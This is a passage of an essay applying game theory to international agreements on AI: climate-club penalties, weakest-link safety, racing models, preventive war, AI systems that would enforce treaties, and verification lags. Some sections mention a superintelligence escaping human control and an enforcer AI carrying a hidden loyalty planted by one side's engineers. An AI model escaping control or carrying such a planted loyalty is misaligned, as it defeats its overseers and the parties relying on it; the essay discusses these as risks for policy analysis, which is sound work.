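Suppose the signatories can impose a penalty on every power that stays out. If m other powers are holding back, an outsider gets mb minus the penalty, and by joining it would get (m + 1)b − c. Joining is at least as good as staying out once the penalty reaches c − b, which is 1.5 in the example. At that penalty, the fourth power gets 1.5 whether it joins or not, and any larger penalty makes joining better. The fifth power is also indifferent at 1.5 and better off joining if the penalty is larger. Once all five have joined, each gets 2.5 and nobody incurs the penalty.

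Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would each maintain a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. When he simulated the club with 15 regions, none joined without a tariff. In one example, the other high-income countries have joined with a carbon price of $25 a ton, and the United States has to decide whether to join. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off with no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4% tariff.

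The size of that gain is a little misleading, because much of it comes from tariffs that the United States would impose on countries still outside the club, and that income disappears as those countries join. But staying out would still hurt the last country outside. If that were the United States, a 2% tariff would cost it about $10 billion a year.

Regions were much harder to recruit into clubs that required a higher carbon price. With a target of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the gains from cooperation. With a target of $100, even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join. At moderate tariffs, the $100 target led to a lower average world carbon price than a $50 target, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff.

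An AI club could deny outsiders advanced chips, cloud computing or access to its markets, but great powers can retaliate. Nordhaus assumes that nobody will, and he would change trade law to forbid it. That assumption would be unsafe for AI, as China showed in 2025 when it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths. A power that expects AI to bring it lasting dominance would also tolerate a far larger penalty than one that only expects to save money.

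*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) acknowledges that the threat of trade restrictions worked in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but argues that restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy.

A small club may also be unable to impose a large enough penalty. If each member can impose a penalty of 0.4 on an outsider, three members can impose 1.2. That is less than the 1.5 needed to make an outsider join, so the other two powers stay out. Four members could impose 1.6, and the fifth power would then join. The club is therefore stable with either three or five members, and its size depends on what each power expects the others to do. Barrett (1999) makes the general point in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that penalties can turn the decision to join into a coordination problem, even though the underlying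 problem is still a prisoner's dilemma.

### When one reckless power endangers everyone

In these models, the benefits of restraint add up, and each power that holds back makes the others a little safer. With some other dangers, everyone's safety depends on whoever does the least to prevent them. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer called this kind of safety a weakest-link good. His example was an island where each citizen builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so the most careless citizen determines how safe the whole island is.

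Suppose safety from AI is like the sea wall. Each of the five powers gets a benefit of 5 if they all hold back, and none if any of them races. Holding back still lowers a power's payoff by 2.5. If the other four hold back, a power gets 2.5 by doing the same and 0 by racing. Nobody can free-ride, because a single racer loses the benefit along with everyone else. This makes it an assurance game, in which either all five hold back or all five race.

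The number of powers still matters here, because each power has to trust all the others at once. It should hold back only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that everyone else will. A single rival therefore has to be at least 50% likely to hold back, but if there are four rivals who decide independently, each has to be about 84% likely to do so.

Whether AI safety is a weakest-link good depends on the danger. The clearest case is a superintelligence that escapes human control and harms every country, whoever built it. Fudenberg and Koh model this by making the risk depend only on the most advanced system. If four powers stop and the one at the frontier carries on, the danger is as great as before. The theft or release of a model that can help people design a pathogen is similar, since one careless developer is enough to cause it.

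Accidents that could happen separately in each country fall in between. If each racing power had an independent 15% chance of causing a global disaster, the total risk would be 56% with five powers racing and 48% with four, so one power's restraint would reduce it by only 8 percentage points. If the other four had already stopped, the same restraint would reduce the risk from 15% to zero. Restraint becomes more valuable as more powers join in, so this case is closer to an assurance game than to Barrett's example.

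AI-assisted fraud and routine cyberattacks fit the additive model better, because each country that controls its own developers and criminals reduces the total. Safety research is what Hirshleifer called a "best-shot" good, since only the most successful effort counts. If one power finds a reliable way to control advanced systems and publishes it, everyone can use it. Each power is therefore tempted to let another pay for the research, although a power that is building dangerous systems needs the results itself.

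Military rivalry can also make powers pivotal, even when the safety benefits add up. Suppose that in the five-power example each outsider's lead lowers every signatory's payoff by 0.3. Three signatories would then get −0.1 each, so a treaty needs at least four. If each outsider's lead lowers a signatory's payoff by more than 1.5, only a treaty of all five is worth keeping. The last power's refusal would then set off a general race, so it does better to sign. This incentive is rather fragile, because it depends on the last power believing that the other four would abandon the treaty.

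The weakest-link argument does not apply to a government that trusts its engineers to keep a superintelligence under control. Such a government may still face a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett objects to treating international problems as mere coordination problems for much the same reason. He says that many of them are coordination problems, but that this does not help us understand the others.

### What more competitors do to safety

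In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) study how the number of competitors affects how much care they take. Their model, which Roussel and colleagues later adapted for two states, allows any number of teams, which could be companies or countries.

Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

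The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's skill, even its own. With n equally placed teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly, by ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also adds a risk of disaster, which matters only if the team would have won anyway, so its expected cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

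s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety because a team that is unlikely to win has less reason to worry about the consequences of its own shortcuts.

The table shows the resulting risk of disaster at μ = 1, where giving up all safety provides as much advantage as going from the lowest skill to the highest.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
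|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Extra teams increase it throughout the table. But Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when skill matters much more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

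The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, as does a leader that can see a rival close behind. With two teams at full enmity and μ = 3, the risk is zero if teams know nothing, about 15% if they know their own skill, and about 30% if they know everyone's. But at lower enmity, knowing everyone's skill can be safer than knowing only one's own, as the last two rows of the table show.

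This complicates the case for openness between rivals. But the information in the model is about the teams' skill. The teams have no agreement, so the model does not cover information about whether rivals are keeping one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that states that learn about their rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and compete harder. They add that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much better chance of victory.

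The model probably makes states look more reckless than they are, because it gives a disaster a value of 0 however terrible it is, which at full enmity is no worse than losing. Roussel and colleagues let the harm from a disaster exceed the value of winning, and find that two states can pause under some conditions. They expect additional players to narrow those conditions, but have not modelled this. Hostility might matter more than the number of players. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, suggests that a moderately hostile laggard won't use a dangerous technology until it has caught up with the leader.

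### Are two powers more stable than five?

Scholars debated how the number of great powers affects stability long before anyone applied the question to AI. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1964, and in more depth in a 1979 book, that two great powers are more stable than several. In his view, two dominant powers know who threatens them, and neither can leave the response to others. They also depend little on allies, so losing one doesn't upset the balance. Waltz thought that with several great powers, governments are more likely to misjudge who will oppose them or to wait for others to act. He accepted that two powers would tend to overreact to each other, but considered this less dangerous than miscalculation.

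Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite, also in 1964. Two powers have only one relationship between them, while five have ten and so have more chances to find common interests that cut across their quarrels. A power with four rivals can also give each, on average, only a quarter of its attention. Arms races should slow too, because only part of any build-up threatens a particular rival. Deutsch and Singer conceded that a multipolar system might not last indefinitely, since it could lose members over time.

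History does little to settle whether cooperation is less stable among several powers than between two. Both world wars began when there were several great powers, while the United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war as the only two superpowers. But they also had nuclear weapons, which may explain the difference better than the number of powers does.

For AI agreements, I find Waltz more convincing than Deutsch and Singer. Free-riding starts once there are three powers, and a weakest-link agreement needs more trust with each power added. Divided attention, which Deutsch and Singer thought made war less likely, makes it harder for a government to detect cheating when it has to watch four foreign AI programmes.

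A third party can also upset a bargain by offering a different one. In an example from Nordhaus, three regions share a gain of 300, and any two of them can agree on how to divide it. If they start with 100 each, the first two can do better by taking 110 each and leaving the third with 80. But the third could then offer the first 120 and keep 90 for itself, which is better for both. Whatever the division, two of the regions can agree on another that gives them both more. This problem doesn't arise with two parties, because each has a veto and neither has another partner to bargain with.

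The best argument for having more powers concerns relative gains. A state may turn down a profitable deal because its rival would profit more. In 1991 Duncan Snidal showed that this concern weakens as the number of states grows. Suppose a deal gives A 3 and B 4, and A cares only about how far its own gain exceeds the average gain of the others. If B is the only other power, A comes out 1 behind and refuses. With three more powers that gain nothing, the others' average is 1, so A comes out 2 ahead and accepts.

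This works only if A worries about all its rivals equally. If the United States measures itself mainly against China, adding India and Russia makes little difference. Snidal's result also helps less when non-signatories share the benefits. In the treaty with three signatories, each signatory gets 0.5 while the other four powers get 1.75 on average. A signatory that subtracts even 30% of that average from its own gain would prefer no treaty.

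### The middle powers

Countries that cannot build frontier AI alone may still decide whether an agreement works. An AI club's most obvious penalty is refusing to sell advanced chips, but this requires the Dutch and Taiwanese governments to take part because the chips depend on ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment after pressure from Washington. Without their cooperation, China could still have bought such equipment elsewhere despite American controls.

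Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so these suppliers could hardly enforce an agreement against Washington as they might against Beijing. China is also trying to replace foreign chips and machines with its own, and as China succeeds, the threat to cut off its supplies is likely to weaken.

Data centres raise a different problem because AI development can move abroad. If an agreement covers only the great powers' own territory, their companies can train forbidden models in the Gulf or anywhere else with enough electricity. Barrett uses the term "trade leakage" for the equivalent problem in environmental policy, where production moves to countries outside a treaty. Suppose leakage cancels 40% of the benefit of each power's restraint, so that b falls from 1 to 0.6 in the five-power example. An agreement among three or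 four powers would no longer benefit its members. All five would have to sign, and each would gain only 0.5 instead of 2.5. Bringing in the host countries could therefore help more than bringing in another great power.

As Barrett points out, leakage has the useful side effect of making threats of trade penalties more credible, because members that are losing business to outsiders have more reason to carry them out. A host that depends on imported chips is also easy to penalise. The Abu Dhabi company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, because it needed American technology more than Chinese technology.

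Most middle powers should find it easier to join than a great power would. They face the same disasters, and they give up little by staying out of a race they could not win. Trade penalties also tend to hurt open economies more. In Nordhaus's simulations with tariffs, Canada joined in 88% of cases, the United States in 70% and China in 63%, though these figures also reflect how costly it would be for each to cut emissions. The hardest middle powers to recruit would be those that depend on the race for income, by renting out data centres or selling chips to whoever is behind.

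## Fast shifts of power and promises that cannot bind

In the repeated games that sustain cooperation, each power's strength stays the same from year to year. Suppose AI is about to make one power much stronger. That power can offer its rival generous terms and promise to keep them. But once it is stronger, it will gain by demanding more, and no court can enforce its promise. A rival that expects this may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

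Fast shifts of power can create a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because the party growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honour it later. If the declining state starts a war for this reason, political scientists call it a preventive war.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that states hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than Russia believed, but could not prove this without revealing how it planned to win. A power with a new AI-built cyberweapon would be in much the same position. The commitment problem is a separate cause of war that can arise even when both sides understand each other's strength and intentions perfectly.

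### When a declining power fights

Two powers divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and neither discounts the future. The declining power would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in the second. The winner keeps the prize from then on, and a war reduces each side's payoff by c.

If the declining power fights at once, it can expect 2p1 − c. If it waits, the best it can hope for in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period its rival needs to offer only as much as the declining power could get by fighting then, which is p2 − c. It therefore fights at once if

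2p1 − c > 1 + (p2 − c).

Suppose c is 0.1. If the declining power's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.2, war now is worth 1.5 to it and peace at most 1.1, so it fights. If its chance is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.3, war now is worth 0.9 and peace up to 1.2, so it does not fight.

Even when the outcome is war, both powers would do better with a deal. The declining power would accept peace in return for the whole of the first prize and half of the second. That deal would give the rising power 0.5, while it expects only 0.3 from an immediate war. But in the second period the rising power can expect 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, from fighting, so it will not leave the declining power more than 0.3, whatever it promised earlier. The most it can credibly promise is therefore less than the 0.5 the declining power needs.

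In Fearon's own version, the two powers divide the prize in every period for ever, which makes decline more dangerous because the declining power stands to lose over many more periods. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the fall from 0.5 to 0.3 that was harmless over two periods leads to an attack, unless the war would do the declining power damage equal to at least four years' worth of the whole prize.

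On this account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, so it may fight even if it never expects an attack. German leaders ran a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing military strength. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks nobody would have found such a promise worth discussing. A stronger Russia would have pushed its interests there anyway, and Austria would have had to give way.

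It is less clear how often fear of decline leads to war. The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious, even about 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so he concludes only that fear of decline made them more willing to gamble. Some declining powers did not fight. Britain let the United States overtake it, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it had a nuclear monopoly that it could expect to lose.

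### How large and how fast the shift must be

The losses from war cancel out of the two-period condition because the rising power keeps everything gained by avoiding war in the second period. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), the declining power instead makes the offers and keeps those gains, and war permanently destroys a share d of the prize. If the powers are patient enough, the declining power fights when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d.

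| Share of the prize that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11 percentage points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 30% | More than 43 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
| 50% or more | No fall is large enough |

The last row is fairly reassuring about nuclear-armed powers, since a nuclear war would surely destroy more than half of what they were competing for. But a declining power might instead sabotage a rival's data centres. That could destroy far less, so a much smaller decline might justify it.

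A slower shift in power leaves more time to compensate the declining side. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year, war destroys 20% of it, the yearly discount factor is 0.9, and the declining power's chance of winning is due to fall from 0.7 to 0.3. War now is worth 5.6 to that power. If the whole fall comes within a year, peace is worth at most 4.96, even if the declining power takes the entire prize that year, so it fights. If the same fall takes three years, it can take the entire prize each year, and peace is worth up to 5.92. An AI advantage that arrives in months leaves hardly any time for such compensation.

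A large advantage from attacking first causes a similar difficulty. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The grim trigger cannot keep the peace between them, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. Powell points out that a state which negotiates instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift of power in the rival's favour.

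Fearon doubts that the advantages of striking first have started wars on their own. Europe's powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914, and they considered these advantages only late in the crisis. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of possible deals and so make other disputes harder to settle. A cyberattack that works only until the victim finds the flaw would have this effect.

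### How quickly AI could change the balance

Following developers trail the leaders by months rather than years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The 12-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index in October does not convert directly into time, but the best American score rose by another 7 points soon afterwards, which suggests that this gap also amounts to months. That last inference is weak because it rests on one jump, and scores jump with each release.

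At the present pace of progress, a seven-month lead is unlikely to transform the military balance. But if AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster, the leader would make nearly six years' worth of progress, at today's pace, in seven months. The same seven-month lag would then leave a follower's systems much further behind in what they could do.

To shift power between states, better AI also has to be turned into something such as weapons or economic output. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative analysis from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the economic route. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, extra output can buy extra labour, which produces more output, and growth may speed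 up as an economy gets larger.

Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, and A starts with twice B's output. When A's economy has doubled, it is three times the size of B's. When it has grown tenfold, it is eleven times the size of B's. No real economy could follow this formula for long, since output would become infinite at a fixed date. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

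Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. If the others trade with each other, they grow as a single bloc, so the leader has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The multiple must apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times a quarter would be twice the world's output. But Britain's rise took generations. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could start pulling away sooner.

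Copying is a more serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest. The leader has to make discoveries, while followers can buy its products, take them apart, steal its secrets or train their own models on its models' answers. No single country has most of the world's factories and workers, either. If American AI companies compete to sell advice to German manufacturers, the new robots will be made in Germany and will build more robots there. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and doubts that the United States is currently coordinated enough to do this. It thinks the most likely version is a US-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

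A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would become rarer once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But the argument about copying physical products still holds, because a buyer can take a robot apart.

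Even a successful attempt would take time. Forethought estimated that once AI can do all human work, factories and machines would at first double about once a year, though it later found faster growth more plausible. If the leader's output doubled every year and everyone else's every two years, a leader that started with half of world output would need more than six years to reach 90%. That is slow compared with the worked examples and would leave time to negotiate. A temporary lead could still become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

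Forethought also raises a problem for any coalition that tries to grow faster than outsiders. If 51 out of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join. A shared ideology might hold them together, but an alliance against a common rival might not last once the rival no longer mattered.

### Whether a lead could be decisive

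Military strength might shift faster than economic output. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to such a shift and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

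Whether a lead is long enough to be decisive depends on how quickly each side can build weapons and defences. Suppose the leader needs 18 months to turn better AI into a working attack. If its rival starts 7 months later and needs 12 months to build a defence, the attack is ready a month before the defence. If the rival needs only 10 months, the defence is ready first.

Fearon is sceptical that AI could disarm a nuclear power. His chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that even a superintelligence could not predict an order that a general chose by tossing a coin in private. It would also struggle to make a first strike on an adversary's nuclear forces succeed, because an enormous number of things would have to go right at the first attempt and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Perfect missile defence, if anyone achieved it, would give the other side a reason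 to smuggle small nuclear devices into the country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

These arguments are persuasive about conquest but less reassuring about the terms on which the powers would live together. Fearon claims that a nuclear state without advanced AI could resist coercion over its vital interests, but few governments would threaten nuclear war over a chip quota or a share of AI profits. A power that fell far behind could therefore keep its independence and still lose most of what an agreement had promised it. Nuclear weapons make preventive war less likely but do little to make the stronger party's promises credible.

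Mueller's point about leaders' beliefs applies here too, because leaders who fear a disarming first strike could attack preventively even if such a strike were technically impossible.

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr expects no single moment at which a power could seize control. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complex and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even real advances would take years to have an effect, because people would have to test discoveries and manufacture products. No power would then have a comprehensive advantage over another, and an attacker would not know when to strike.

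Mazarr thinks that neither the American nor the Chinese government has so far behaved as if a decisive moment were close. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr thinks the greater danger is a series of serious but separate harms, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes control, few of which would come from another great power.

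Mazarr's picture fits events so far better than Aschenbrenner's. The leaders have changed places often, and rivals have copied most advances within months. But the case for a sudden jump rests on what would happen if AI systems did AI research without people, which nobody has yet seen. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change both governments' calculations. In Powell's terms, he is betting that no single step will be large enough to justify a war.

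### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

The most natural remedy is to make a deal early. If two powers each have an even chance of getting everything or nothing, both may prefer a guaranteed half, because the second half is worth less to a government than the first. For example, if a government values a share at its square root, a guaranteed half is worth 0.71 to it and the gamble is worth 0.5.

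But the time for such a deal may already be passing, since the United States is ahead. Optimism is also an obstacle. In this example, a government prefers the gamble if it puts its own chance of winning above 71%, and both governments can believe this at once, though they cannot both be right. American officials who expect to stay ahead and Chinese officials who expect wide use of AI to matter more than the best model may each think that waiting favors their country.

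The deeper problem is that the uncertainty about who will lead eventually ends. Once a leader emerges, it has the same reason to break an old promise as a new one. In the two-period example, a treaty that gives each side half of the second prize is therefore still worth only 0.3 to the loser. Agreements that fix shares of AI's benefits in advance have the same problem, because the loser can count on its share only if the leader still has reason to hand it over.

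An early deal is more useful if the powers use their period of equality to limit what the eventual leader can gain by breaking it. They could increase what a breach would make it lose. If the rising power lost an extra 0.2 by breaking the agreement, for instance in assets held abroad, it would expect only 0.5 from a war in the second period and could credibly leave its rival the other 0.5. They could also limit the shift in power. If the declining power's chance of winning fell to 0.4 instead of 0.2, the rising power could again expect no more than 0.5 from fighting.

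Fearon observes that a rising state may have good reason to give away some of its new strength, because this may avert an attack. He sees an example in the "compensation" of classical European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain something too. The modern equivalent would be giving rivals advanced chips or copies of trained models. A copied model has the advantage that the donor cannot take it back. But the donor might keep a better one secret, and every copy creates another chance of theft or misuse.

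Concessions that strengthen a rival also change the next round of bargaining. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to give Stalin some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because it did not trust him to stop there, and the Soviet Union invaded. Powell discusses a later result of Fearon's in which such bargaining stays peaceful as long as small concessions change the military balance only slightly, but can break down if one concession suddenly makes the recipient much stronger. Monthly deliveries of chips should therefore be safer than handing over a trained model that lets a rival catch up at once.

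Renegotiation clauses also work best when relative strength changes slowly, because regular talks can then adjust the terms before either side would rather fight. Without such talks, a treaty that gives each side half becomes dangerous as soon as one side can expect 0.7 from a war. But a declining power knows that any renegotiation will go against it. In the two-period example, talks in the second period would give it between 0.1 and 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 it needs to stay at peace in the first. The clause would prevent a war in the second period without making one in the first any less likely. A guaranteed minimum would help, but the stronger power would have to honour it, which raises the commitment problem again.

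Mazarr's remedy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, depends less on promises. He wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes, but concedes that they trust each other too little for pledges to be enough. Each side would also watch the other closely, keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its data centres and essential services harder to destroy.

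The two-period example supports the emphasis on resilience. A declining power with a 0.8 chance of winning attacks because war is worth 1.5 and peace 1.1. If dispersed and hardened facilities lowered that chance to 0.6, war would also be worth 1.1, and the power would have no reason to attack. But Mazarr's measures include concealing parts of the AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for treaty inspectors to find data centres. Two powers that both invest heavily to avoid falling behind may also find it hard to slow down for safety, so the approach does more to prevent war than to support restraint.

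### AI systems that carry out a treaty

A more radical proposal is to have AI enforce agreements. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI might solve commitment problems if its builders could give it any goal they chose. Rivals could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems whose goal was to carry it out, and give those systems enough military capability to enforce it. Neither side would then have to trust the other's future governments.

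The suggestion is a small part of a longer argument that AI able to do everything people can do would make extremely durable institutions possible. Human institutions drift because leaders die, successors have other priorities, and the people who carry out orders have their own interests. An AI system could preserve both a treaty's text and a detailed understanding of what its founders meant, and could apply that understanding to cases they never considered.

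Storing the record is the easy part. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong there only about 0.03% of the time. Keeping copies in many places would also protect the record against any disaster short of a global one.

Keeping the system's goals from changing as it learns is harder. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several safeguards. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no time to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also brief several copies in different ways, let them debate, and take a majority vote. Other AI systems could supervise those doing long tasks, and the institution could test all of them in simulated emergencies. The researchers are fairly confident that goals can be stored and a dominant institution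 defended, but less certain that AI systems can be made faithful to a goal and kept that way. They claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to build them.

For a rival to trust such a system, both sides would need a reliable way to check what it will do, and nobody has one yet. The check would have to rule out a hidden loyalty that one side's engineers had planted during training. A majority vote among copies of the system would not protect against this, because every copy would share the flaw. The weaker side would also have to run the check itself or with tools it trusted, although its experts would probably understand the most advanced systems less well than the leader's experts would.

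Control of the hardware is just as important. If the enforcer runs only in data centres on one power's territory, that power may be able to switch it off. Copies would therefore have to run in several countries, with no single government able to alter or stop them all. The enforcer would also need access to whatever it must check, and clear instructions for cases where the parties disagree about what counts as a breach.

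The enforcer would not necessarily need an army. In the two-period example, an extra penalty of 0.2 is enough to make the rising power's promise credible, and an AI system that controlled deposited funds or the keys to jointly owned chips might be able to impose that penalty. This is probably the most promising form of the idea, because rivals could try it on small matters first. But it fails if the leader can gain more by breaking the agreement than it would lose by forfeiting any deposit. To restrain a power that might achieve a decisive strategic advantage, the enforcer would have to be stronger than that power and stay stronger as new AI systems appeared, which would make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

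Creating the new institution would also be dangerous. Handing armed forces to it would itself shift power greatly, and a government that doubted the system's neutrality would have a reason to attack before the handover. Transferring the forces gradually would help, as it does with chips. The proposal also requires AI that is about as capable as people at everything, and the powers may need a credible agreement before such AI exists.

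### The danger of a permanent mistake

If nobody can break a treaty, its founders' mistakes become permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution to enforce such a treaty and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its purpose for millions of years. They acknowledge that this could be an existential catastrophe if the founders chose their values badly. The founders might divide resources according to their strength when they signed, leave out countries that had no AI to bargain with, or overlook a moral question that later generations considered obvious.

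The United Nations is a mild example. Any amendment to its 1945 Charter needs the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. France and the United Kingdom still have vetoes, while India, the world's most populous country, does not. Other states can at least ignore the Council or work around it, which would be much harder if an armed AI system were instructed to preserve the original terms.

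Refusing every permanent arrangement has dangers too. Some stability may be necessary to prevent one power from later imposing something worse, and a durable ban on certain weapons might be worth having. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest institutions that can change only through a few processes the founders approve, such as democratic votes or further moral reflection. The parties could also begin with an agreement meant to last a few decades and extend it as they became more confident.

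Allowing a treaty to be amended or to expire partly reopens the commitment problem. If the parties can amend it by negotiation, the stronger one will press for amendments, and if each has a veto, whoever benefits from a bad clause can keep it. If the treaty has an expiry date, a power that expects to be stronger by then can wait for it. The powers could limit this problem with a narrow treaty that binds them firmly on a few points, such as not attacking one another and not cutting off an agreed minimum of benefits, and leaves everything else to ordinary politics. They would still have to settle who may change those points, and a power that expects to decline will want changes to be as difficult as possible.

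## Verification: detecting a breach in time

Parties to a treaty cannot respond to a breach they have not noticed, so they need verification, a way to check that the others comply. Whether a party gains from cheating depends largely on the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery by the other parties.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cheat got the temptation payoff T for one period before its rival responded. Suppose the rival notices nothing until L periods have passed. Cheating is then worth

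T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L × P/(1 − δ),

while keeping the agreement is still worth R/(1 − δ). Cooperation can last only if

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps the agreement if a breach would stay hidden for six periods (0.9^6 is 0.53) but cheats if it would stay hidden for seven (0.9^7 is 0.48).

The table gives the longest tolerable lag for other temptation payoffs. The last column includes a 10% chance in each period that one side wins the race permanently, which lowers the effective discount factor to 0.81.

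| Temptation payoff (T) | Longest lag, no early end to the race | Longest lag, 10% chance of an end each period |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 15 periods | 7 periods |
| 5 | 6 periods | 3 periods |
| 9 | 2 periods | 1 period |

Faster detection makes cooperation easier to sustain, as greater patience does. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, observe that even fairly impatient states can cooperate if they can recognise a breach and respond to it quickly.

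Uncertain detection can still deter a breach. Suppose each period is worth 5 to a power that cheats undetected, 3 under cooperation and 1 after detection, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the chance of discovery is the same in every period, one in nine is enough to deter cheating. The average breach would then last nine periods, whereas a fixed detection lag could be no longer than six. The average can be longer because the cheat might be caught in the first period, and early punishment reduces its total payoff more than late punishment does.

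### What else the inspectors see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspection that shows a military base has no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. The paper points out that fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain why such agreements are rare, since a state could in principle prove its compliance by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

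Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

In one model, a state monitors another that may secretly arm. Suppose that lasting peace is worth 10 to the two states combined, while conflict would give the monitor 4 and the other state 3. The other state could secure 8 if it managed to arm. An attempt lowers its payoff by 0.1 and has an even chance of success within one period, and the discount factor is 0.9. Since the monitor could get 4 by fighting, it can offer up to 6 of the 10 in return for compliance. The other state will accept and comply only if the monitor has at least a 59% chance in each period of discovering an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

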